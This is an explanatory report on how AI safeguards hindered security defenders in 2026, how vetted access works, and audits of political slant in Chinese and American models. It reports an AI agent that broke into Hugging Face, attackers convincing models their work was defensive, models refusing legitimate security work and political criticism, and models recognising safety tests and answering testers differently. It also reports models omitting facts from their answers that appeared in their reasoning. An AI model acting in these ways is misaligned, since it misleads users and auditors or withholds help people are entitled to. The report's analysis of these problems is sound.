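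The case also doesn't establish that Chinese companies restrict security work less than American ones. Hugging Face compared hosted American models with a self-hosted Chinese model, and a self-hosted model has no service filter, wherever it was made. The company does not report trying GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, or an American open-weight model on its own machines. But the leading open-weight models in July were Chinese, so a team that needed to download a strong model was likely to choose one of them.

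There is little reason to doubt the refusals Hugging Face reported. OpenAI investigated the intrusion alongside the company and did not dispute them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate security work. Hugging Face's account is first-hand, but the company did not publish the blocked requests or the error messages, and its business depends on open models. News reports, including Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* and one from The Record, repeat what the company disclosed. The post-mortem that Lee helped write, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), is not fully independent either, because Hugging Face's team reviewed it.

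Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Lee also advised having a tested model as the fallback, rather than relying on an exception process.

### Why a filter blocks defenders too

A filter that checks only the text of a request can't determine who sent it or who owns the system it concerns. Hugging Face wanted to know what the commands in its log had done. An attacker whose break-in had partly failed could submit the same log with the same question and use the answer to fix the attack.

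The sender of a request can explain its purpose, but an attacker can write the same explanation. Soni and Singh note that attackers in recent breaches persuaded models that the work was legitimate defense. A filter that accepted such claims would mainly stop attackers who didn't lie about their purpose.

A filter has to treat identical requests the same way, so making it stricter or looser can't separate defenders from attackers. Suppose 1,000 people submit the same piece of attack code, 950 of them defenders and 50 of them attackers. The filter must either block all 1,000 requests or allow them all.

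An identity check gives the provider information that isn't in the request. Suppose the provider vets these users and approves 700 of the defenders and, by mistake, two attackers. It can then help the 700 defenders while still blocking the other 48 attackers. The other 250 defenders, who never applied or didn't pass, are still refused.

Vetting can confirm that someone works for a security company, but not that they have permission to attack a particular server on a particular day. A criminal could also steal an approved account. Providers therefore limit which systems a user may test, require stronger login security and continue to monitor use.

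In July 2026 Anthropic divided the cyber activities it blocked on its Opus and Sonnet models into two categories. The first covered activities it considered almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and users could not apply for an exception. The second covered activities that also have legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, and security professionals could apply to have those blocks loosened.

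### Other defenders who met refusals

Such refusals began before the summer. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April to find interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a widely used tool for tracking code changes. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request, and the error message Helton reproduces included a link to apply for vetted access.

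Andrew Ng, co-founder of Coursera, reported a more direct parallel to the Hugging Face case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team wanted to review the security of OpenWorker, its open-source agent for office tasks. The team tried Claude Code running Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped possible lines of attack, then refused to go further. Claude Code's safeguards flagged the request, and the tool proposed switching to a less capable model. They completed the review with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

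This case is fairly well documented because Ng was describing his own team's work and named every model involved. He did not say what the Chinese models found, or whether his team tried the weaker model that Claude Code offered. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he campaigns for open-weight models and his team ran the Chinese ones inside OpenWorker itself.

Ng wrote that he saw no security benefit in refusing to help a team find flaws in its own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so anyone looking for a way to attack its users could submit the same files and claim the project as their own. A filter reading the code could not distinguish that person from Ng's team, though an identity check could.

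The largest group of complaints came from Bitcoin developers. From 30 July, thieves used a flaw in Coldcard hardware wallets, which store the keys to people's bitcoin, to steal well over $100 million. Volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team responded by using AI to search other Bitcoin software for flaws. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns* reports that they relied mainly on Kimi K3 and had limited access to Western systems. By 8 August they had scanned 501 projects and reported 7,958 findings, 1,280 of which they rated high or critical.

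Rob Hamilton, one of the group's leaders and the head of the insurance company AnchorWatch, had passed OpenAI's identity check months earlier, but OpenAI's safeguards still stopped him from continuing to analyse code in which he had already found and responsibly reported a problem. Days later he gained access to Daybreak Blue, the lower of OpenAI's two vetted tiers, and was blocked again within 19 minutes. He was red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test its defences. OpenAI's current rules reserve that work for the higher tier, so the second block may have been intended.

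Francis Pouliot, the founder of the exchange Bull Bitcoin, said the American models he pays for refused to check a security fix for a project he was auditing. A Chinese model had found a way to steal money from the project, demonstrated it on a private test network and helped to write the fix.

Most of this evidence consists of posts on X that Bitcoin Magazine collected, without the prompts or the replies. The scan is better documented than the individual refusals, but its totals include reported flaws that haven't been confirmed. Maintainers have validated many of the serious ones, though the article doesn't give a number. One developer posted that an American model had merely agreed with the user while a Chinese model had reported "78 critical vulnerabilities", but the comparison means little unless someone has checked those vulnerabilities.

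The developers' campaign for access suggests that many of them would rather have used American models. On 10 August the Bitcoin Policy Institute published an open letter from more than 70 organisations asking AI companies for trusted access. The letter describes open-weight models as less capable alternatives that defenders have to fall back on, while Bitcoin Magazine's headline says that Chinese models beat the restricted American ones.

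A model that helps with security work may still refuse other kinds of requests. Some defenders praise Kimi K3 for allowing their work, but Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from the same company, Moonshot, refused nearly all the protein-design requests in RefusalBench.

### The argument over false refusals

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". He expects the gap to widen as open-weight models improve. An attacker can use any model, including a stolen or modified one, and ignore usage policies, while a defender at a law-abiding company may have only the tools the company has approved.

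Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that during an attack a security team can't have its tools refuse to examine malicious code, or have its account flagged for asking. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, cited the case as proof that the safeguards had harmed defence.

Others think false refusals are worth tolerating, because a defender who meets one can often use another tool, as Hugging Face did, whereas a company can't undo a break-in that its model helped with. The intrusion gives this view some support, since safeguards similar to those that hindered Hugging Face's investigators might have exposed it. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure its models' full hacking ability, and it later concluded in a technical report that its normal safeguards would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. This is the company's own assessment,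 and detecting the attack wouldn't necessarily have stopped it.

Both sides make assumptions about what an attacker can get elsewhere. If an open-weight model can do the same job, a refusal by an American company barely hinders the attacker and may delay an honest user by hours. GLM-5.2 could analyse an attack log, so blocking that task on Claude probably protected very few people. Building a new attack against well-defended software is different. The best American models were still clearly ahead of the open-weight ones in the summer, so strangers who were refused this help couldn't easily get it elsewhere.

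This suggests loosening safeguards task by task instead of removing them. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, made a similar argument to Soni and Singh. He agreed that American safeguards were giving Chinese companies an opening, but wanted American companies to control who gets which abilities instead of applying one refusal rule to everyone.

### How vetted access works now

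OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its programme, then called Trusted Access for Cyber, and urged other defenders to apply. When Reuters asked whether the safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to its blog post about the incident, and Anthropic did not immediately reply.

Both companies now offer several levels of access. The table is based on OpenAI's published rules as of the end of November 2026 and the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

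| Level | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, code review | GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, red-teaming, vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Excludes penetration testing |
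| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing attack code | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |

Work like Hugging Face's log analysis belongs in the lowest level of either programme. But a company with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals only on some of OpenAI's models, such as GPT-6 Sol. It would need Daybreak Red for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's programme covers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but its list does not include Fable, the model that refused Ng's team.

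OpenAI checks individuals' government ID as part of verifying their identity, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 October, individuals have also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that confirms who is logging in, according to OpenAI's guide. Anthropic asks for a photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of a genuine testing operation, such as professional certifications or an edited report from an earlier test.

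Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. In October its target for applications was seven business days. Two days is quick for a background check, but the intruders were inside Hugging Face's systems for only about that long, according to the dates in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A team that applies after discovering an attack may not be approved until the attack is over. Red Team Access has a two-week target, which Anthropic is currently missing because of high demand.

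Approved users can still be refused. Daybreak is off by default, so an approved user who forgets to turn it on gets the ordinary refusals. OpenAI says requests may still fail if they look high-risk or too ambiguous, and Anthropic warns that its filters may block permitted work while it refines them. OpenAI has also removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users because of a technical error on its side, and asked them to apply again.

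Many companies hire an outside security firm after a break-in, as Hugging Face did, and these firms face another obstacle. Anthropic's initial approval covers only work on a firm's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval to use Claude for clients. Anthropic aims to review those applications in about a week. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but those users can't give customers access to Daybreak.

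Some defenders can't join the vetting programmes. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Anthropic considers whether an applicant's government could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Neither company offers its models in mainland China, so a hospital's security team there can't use vetting to get past a refusal. The team can still use an open-weight model, as can attackers.

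Even where vetting works well, it gives the AI company a say in how others defend themselves. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, with some exceptions, so that it can look for misuse. Hugging Face valued GLM-5.2 partly because the attack data never left Hugging Face's machines. Delangue also valued independence, saying, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." A company with the same priorities may keep a self-hosted model even after joining a vetted programme.

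### Z.ai restricts GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, a month after Hugging Face's disclosure, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with restrictions of its own. The company, whose earlier model had helped defenders get around American restrictions, was now deciding which defenders to trust. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

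Reports disagree about how much Z.ai restricted during those two weeks. Axios and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) say only selected partners could use the model. KrASIA reports that Z.ai reserved only the most sensitive cyber functions for partners and verified users. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, lists prices for using the model through subscriptions and Z.ai's API. If those prices applied from the start, ordinary customers could already use GLM-5.3 for coding and only the riskier functions required vetting, which would fit KrASIA's account.

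Z.ai also added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests but allow legitimate defensive tests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). For defenders without approval, it launched OpenVuln, which uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and it offered free-standing scans to maintainers of open-source projects. A scanning service gives people some of the defensive benefit without direct control of the model. It could have helped a team like Ng's, but not one that needed to interpret an attack log.

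Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese company had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia helped write Z.ai's risk framework, so Wagner is well informed but not independent.

American and Chinese companies were now both checking who used their models. OpenAI and Anthropic can keep doing so for as long as they host their models, but Z.ai could control access only until it released the weights. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the leading edge would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was criticising a competitor weeks after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, but Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after release.

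Anyone can now download the weights from Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, which recently showed more than 410,000 downloads in a month. Z.ai's partner checks do not apply to those copies, so security teams can prepare the model for their next incident, and attackers can prepare it for their own use, without applying to anyone.

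## 2026: what audits find in Chinese models' political answers

The Chinese models that helped security defenders in the summer of 2026 come from companies that must still follow China's political content rules. Audits from 2026 found that most recent Chinese models answer political questions instead of refusing them, but their answers often repeat the Chinese government's position. The audits report very different rates, and their findings conflict on whether asking in English helps, largely because they tested different products and scored answers differently.

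### Fewer refusals, more official positions

The broadest audit came from Vals AI, a company that tests models, in October 2026. Ozerov writes that the company asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The main comparison covers ten Chinese models, 11 American ones and one each from Canada, France, Germany and South Korea. The questions called for facts, opinions or views on what governments should do. The models answered in their own words in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese (the standard in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong).

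Vals scored each model's "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the Chinese government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sides with government authority on a question of principle. An accurate answer can count as pro-China if it states an official position, so the score measures viewpoint rather than falsehood.

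DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely did, and often endorsed official positions instead. But when Vals asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and wrote that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively. Some non-Chinese models occasionally repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The main chart appears to rank the models from DeepSeek R1, which leaned most towards China, to the American model Grok 4.7, which leaned least. In that ranking, South Korea's Solar Pro 4 leaned more towards China than four of the ten Chinese models, so a model's country is only a rough guide to its answers.

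A model's score also depends on how the scorer treats refusals. Vals lets readers count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. Suppose model A refuses 60 of 100 questions, leans towards China in 30 answers and criticises it in 10. Its average is 0.2 if refusals count as 0, 0.8 if they count as +1 and 0.5 if they are left out. Model B answers all 100 questions, leaning towards China in 50 answers, criticising it in 20 and giving 30 mixed answers, which count as 0. Its average is 0.3 by every method. So model A looks less pro-China than model B if refusals count as 0, but more pro-China if they count as +1 or are left out.

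The German AI company Aleph Alpha published an audit on 28 September. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the study, Aleph Alpha tested six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot with 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen protests, Taiwan's status, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its scoring system classified each answer as a balanced explanation, a repetition of the party's position, an evasion or a refusal. The share of balanced answers ranged from 17% to 41%, depending on the model.

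DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions, which fits what Vals found for another recent DeepSeek model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and Mistral Small, a French model, 92%. The best Chinese model was 29 points below Claude, not much more than the 22 points between Claude and Mistral, so the choice of Western model also mattered a great deal.

Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies, in competition with Chinese models, so it has a commercial interest in making them look bad. But it published its method and examples of the answers, so others can check its judgements. It also found that the Chinese models' answers to general questions unrelated to China were mostly balanced. The low percentages are for questions the company chose because they were sensitive.

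Qwen drew wider attention on 2 October, when CBS News reported on research that found censorship and China-friendly narratives in the model. According to the report, Qwen did not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests. The research was probably Hirundo's test of Qwen3.6. Luria reports that Hirundo, which sells modified versions of Qwen, published that test in October.

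In 2023 refusals were the most obvious sign of censorship. BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions that Pan and Xu asked it in Chinese. China's testing rules have since given companies a reason to train their models to answer. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an audit by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Slovakia, notes that a model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in its test. The companies probably write those questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many others. China Media Project recalls that a year before its early 2026 study of Qwen3, developers thought the worst Chinese models were capable only of "half-baked censorship".

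The size of this shift is uncertain because none of these audits tested models from 2023 and 2026 on the same questions. DeepSeek may even have shifted in the opposite direction. Its R1 model refused fewer than 2% of the sensitive questions in the University of Southern California's test, while V4 Pro refused about two thirds of those in Aleph Alpha's. But the tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

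### China's positions in answers about other countries

Most tests of Chinese models use questions about China. CEIAS instead tested whether China's political rules affect answers about other countries. It wrote 40 questions and asked each one about 37 places, including Estonia, Brazil, Iran, the United States and Taiwan. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to press freedom, surveillance and the treatment of minorities. Some were about a country's position on international issues, such as the war in Ukraine or the disputes in the South China Sea.

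CEIAS sent the questions to DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 in English on 2 and 3 April 2026, and in Mandarin at the end of the month. It used the routing service OpenRouter rather than the model makers' apps. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 0 if it mentioned China only where relevant, 1 if it added a few unnecessary references, 2 if material about China displaced much of the answer, and 3 if it barely discussed the country in the question and sounded like official Chinese rhetoric.

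One high-scoring answer came from Kimi, which was asked how Australia views the international order. It began with a sentence about Australia, then described how China promotes peace under Communist Party leadership. On politically sensitive topics, about one in three of Kimi's English answers and one in four of DeepSeek's scored 2 or 3. Excluding Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 English answers (just under 10%) scored 2 or 3, and about 68% of those were complete diversions.

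The subject of a question mattered much more than the country it was about. Questions about food, geography, history or education produced ordinary answers for nearly every country, friendly to China or not. On questions about political opposition, Kimi failed 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%. The diversions used the same few phrases for every country, including "non-interference in internal affairs" and "win-win cooperation".

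The table shows the share of answers that scored 2 or 3. The last column covers all of CEIAS's questions about Taiwan, including the harmless ones.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, in English | Same topics, in Mandarin | All 40 questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 97.5% |

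One of the ten topics, each country's policy towards Taiwan, helps explain the apparent contradiction in Qwen's row. Qwen failed 86% of the time on that topic in English, which accounts for more than half of its 14% average failure rate. Its average on the other nine topics was about 6%. Qwen could discuss most countries' politics normally but could almost never discuss Taiwan. When CEIAS asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, then described its food as part of Chinese cuisine.

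CEIAS did not check whether the answers were correct. A false answer about Kenya would score 0 if it left out Chinese rhetoric, so GLM's 8% does not measure its accuracy. CEIAS asked each question only once per language, and people did not score the answers independently. OpenRouter passes requests to several hosting companies, which may add their own instructions or run altered versions of a model. CEIAS thinks China's AI rules are the likely cause of the diversions. The official phrases support this, but the test can't separate the rules from other influences on training.

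Aleph Alpha found a milder example of the same pattern when it asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States. The model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's way of governing the internet. Jarvis AI also reports that Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, followed the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha links this to about 3,500 training records, out of 9.3 million, that Nvidia had produced with DeepSeek and Qwen. Such a small share could matter if those records covered the subjects in the test, but Aleph Alpha has not proved that they caused the slant.

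### Does asking in another language help?

CEIAS's results suggest that someone who can't get a straight answer in Mandarin may get one by asking in English. On the ten most sensitive topics, the four models' average failure rate was 59% in Mandarin and 24% in English.

Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* reaches the opposite conclusion. In 2025 the press freedom organisation tested the DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. It set the accounts' location to New York and their language to Simplified Chinese. Questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same refusals and official answers as questions in Mandarin. None of the chatbots gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate.

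Of the three chatbots, DeepSeek refused most often and most plainly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer and sometimes misleading answers. When asked about China's place in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index, DeepSeek replied with an apology that it had not been trained to answer, Qwen gave the previous year's ranking and added that China guarantees freedom of expression, and Ernie called the organisation a "Western political instrument".

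The difference between hosted apps and the models behind them probably explains part of this disagreement. An app's service filter can block a question in any language. DeepSeek's filter blocked nearly as many questions in English as in Chinese when Ablove and colleagues tested it. CEIAS avoided the companies' apps, so its results depend more on the models, whose training differs between languages. Reporters Without Borders also gives no refusal rates by language, so its description "almost identical" could miss a difference that a count would show.

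Tests that compared models' answers mostly agree with CEIAS that language matters:

- Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences were much larger in Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese were also slightly more favourable than answers in Traditional Chinese.
- Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, put 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high. R1's bias was strongest in Simplified Chinese and nearly absent in English.
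- *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 17 models' answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. Fifteen of the models changed their position measurably with the language.

English is not always the better choice, though. China Media Project's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* (October 2025) describes asking Qwen whether negative opinion of China abroad threatens its national security. According to Lingua Sinica's summary, the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how China manages its image, while the English ones sounded like China's foreign ministry. One English answer attributed much of the criticism to "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing". The researchers suggest that English speakers may be a priority audience for official narratives. A single question is weak evidence for that, but it does show that English can produce the more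 official answer.

Counting only refusals can mislead. In June 2024, Willison (2024) shared a finding that Alibaba's Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English. By that measure, the model would seem much freer in Chinese, but the tone of the replies varied wildly, and some were "indignant nationalist propaganda".

Differences in what studies measure may also explain why researchers disagree about whether language matters more than a model's country. Pan and Xu found that refusal rates differed more between Chinese and other models than between languages. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) measured bias in what models wrote in response to 36,000 prompts about 60 political issues. Language had the larger effect on issues concerning China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the model's country better predicted bias on American issues. A model's origin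 may largely determine whether it refuses, while the language of the question may have more influence on the viewpoint of its answer.

### Other reasons the results differ

The gap between app and model remained in late 2026. On 17 November, AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, six questions about feminism in China. When asked in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts, DeepSeek's app displayed the model's reasoning as it worked. The model found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarise reports of closed accounts. The app then replaced everything with one line saying that the subject was beyond its scope. An auditor who recorded only the final screen would have counted a refusal and missed the relevant information shown earlier. The test took place on a single night, so it can't show how often this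 happens.

The instructions given with a question also change the answer. Ozerov tested this by telling models that a company in a particular country was using them internally. Placing the company in the United States generally reduced the models' lean towards China, and some models gave more favourable answers when it was in mainland China. A business outside China and an auditor who gives no such instruction could therefore get different answers from the same copy of the model.

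Chinese models typically refused fewer questions and endorsed official positions less often when Vals ran them inside coding-agent software, which lets a model use tools and work in steps. An audit of a chatbot may therefore overstate the slant in the same model's work as an agent. Vals did not establish the reason for the difference, but the agent software supplies its own instructions, which may make a model treat a political question less like one from a member of the public.

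Forcing models to answer only yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially. A model that would have written a mixed answer must choose a side. Vals also found that models asked this way were much more likely to reason about which answer the tester expected. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' awareness of being tested for safety rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models. If models also recognise political audits, they may answer auditors differently from ordinary users, and the difference could go in either direction.

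Auditors can also build the slant into the question. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time. This measures how well a model resists a falsehood, which is harder than answering a neutral question. With only ten claims, the result also depends heavily on each claim chosen, so the 60% cannot be compared with Aleph Alpha's or CEIAS's percentages.

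Finally, the auditors defined a good answer differently. Vals would rate an essay that condemned the Chinese government without giving its side as strongly critical, while CEIAS would give it 0, the best possible score. Aleph Alpha might not call it balanced. The model or person grading the answers can also make errors. CEIAS used Claude as its judge, and for its test of Qwen, Interpretic AI used a language model that it did not name. Reporters Without Borders used its own staff, who know the subject well but work for an organisation that China's censors target.

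Because of these differences, no single rate of slant can be given for Chinese models. Auditors with different methods and interests all found that the models often follow official positions on Taiwan, human rights and political opposition, which makes this the best-supported finding. Rankings of individual models are less reliable. Kimi did much worse than Qwen on other countries' politics in CEIAS's test, but Qwen3.8 Max appears above Kimi K3 in Vals's chart, which covers newer models and questions about China.

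### Slant that users don't notice

When DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses to answer, the user knows to look for another source. A user who asks about Australia and gets an answer about the Communist Party will probably also notice that something is wrong. But nearly a third of the English answers that CEIAS flagged were only partly diverted, and a reader could mistake the official material in them for relevant background.

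Omissions are even harder to notice. CEIAS cites research by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning, but the model reworded them or left them out of the answer. A user who reads only the answer cannot tell that the missing fact was in the reasoning.

Slant can also enter nonpolitical work. Ozerov found that some models helping with routine tasks inserted official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's latest image model did this too, so avoiding Chinese models doesn't fully prevent it. Someone who asks for a chart or a customer form may never check how it labels Taiwan.

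Some people use Chinese models without knowing it. Luria lists American companies that have built on them: the programming company Cursor and the legal AI company Harvey used Kimi, and Thomson Reuters developed its in-house model from Qwen. Companies can retrain a model before using it. Vals found that some modified versions of Qwen leaned less towards China and endorsed official positions less often, though some of their answers still showed the original lean.

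The small decision models that approve or block requests are even less visible, because users never see their output. Vals found that several of them assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions. Leybovich reports that a Cloudflare model was biased against requests about China by 15.8 points, almost the same as Perplexity's, while Google's showed a bias of 5.1 points. If one of these models blocks a request, the user may see a refusal from an American product and have no reason to suspect that the subject of China contributed to it.

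## 2026: what audits find in American models' political answers, and what switching fixes

American models refused almost none of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics. But audits from 2026 found that several American models often refuse to write criticism of authoritarian rulers, and that the models' answers about China favour its government more when the question is in Chinese. Switching to an American model doesn't always get a franker answer, and changing the language of the question sometimes helps more.

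### Refusals to criticise authoritarian rulers

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test the Board ran in March 2026 on ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta funds the Board through a trust but, according to the Board, had no role in this research.

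The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no such laws or don't enforce them. In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole. It asked every model for five protest flyers and five satirical limericks about each target, in separate requests, for a total of 400 requests per model. It sent the requests in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

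On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the places that permit criticism and 34% of requests about those that restrict it. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the places that restrict it. The estimate is imprecise because the test covered only ten places, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 3 to 27.

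| Model | Maker | Refused, places that permit criticism | Refused, places that restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

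The table leaves out Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini because the Board's discussion of individual models doesn't give both figures for them. The overall averages imply that the two together refused about two thirds of the requests about restrictive countries.

DeepSeek's models refused about as often as Llama and Gemini 3 Pro, and much less often than Claude. A model's country therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will write the flyer. Neither does its company, since one Google model refused nothing and another refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests in both groups, which looks like general caution about political persuasion. Whether Llama refused depended entirely on whom the user wanted to criticise.

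Some refusals cited foreign laws. When the Board asked Gemini 3 Pro for a flyer about Thailand's king, the model declined to produce "content that critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws". Those laws, which ban insulting a monarch, don't apply in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five flyers about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and one refusal cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. As the Board warns, a model's explanation of its own refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

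The Board could not determine the cause. The models may have picked up associations from their training text, or their makers may have trained them to avoid putting users at risk. Board member Nicolas Suzor writes in *An Export We Don’t Want* that many of the effects could come from inadequate checking by the companies rather than deliberate censorship. Laws against criticism can't be the whole explanation, because Claude was also reluctant to criticise the authorities in Taiwan, which the Board counts among five places that permit criticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four. Osmonbekov (2026) asked the companies about the findings for *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, but Meta declined to comment and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

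The Board also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a government had done a good job and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The models refused to answer 41% of these for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but often apparently out of caution rather than approval of the government. The reasons given mentioned risk in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for the free places.

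On these questions, switching models could reverse the answer. DeepSeek V3.2 sided with the authorities in all 60 of its answers about China, while Grok 4 Fast did so in 2% of its 60. But Grok sided with the authorities in Chile and the United States about as rarely, 2% and 3% of the time, so a user can learn little about China from its answers.

Two kinds of written criticism can't represent all political speech, and the Board says it deliberately kept its set of prompts small. The Board reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the extra content filters turned off, so people who use ChatGPT or DeepSeek's own app may get different results. It tested only in English and sent no requests from inside any of the ten places. All six companies have since released newer models.

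### How state media gets into a model

An American model can also repeat a foreign government's position because its maker trained it on text the government wrote. *State media control influences large language models*, a May 2026 study in Nature by Waight, Yang and colleagues, traces how this happens with Chinese state media.

The researchers began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles. The government had scripted about 531,000 of them for newspapers to print, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share was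 as high as 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across other websites, so a company can't remove most of this material by leaving out official sources.

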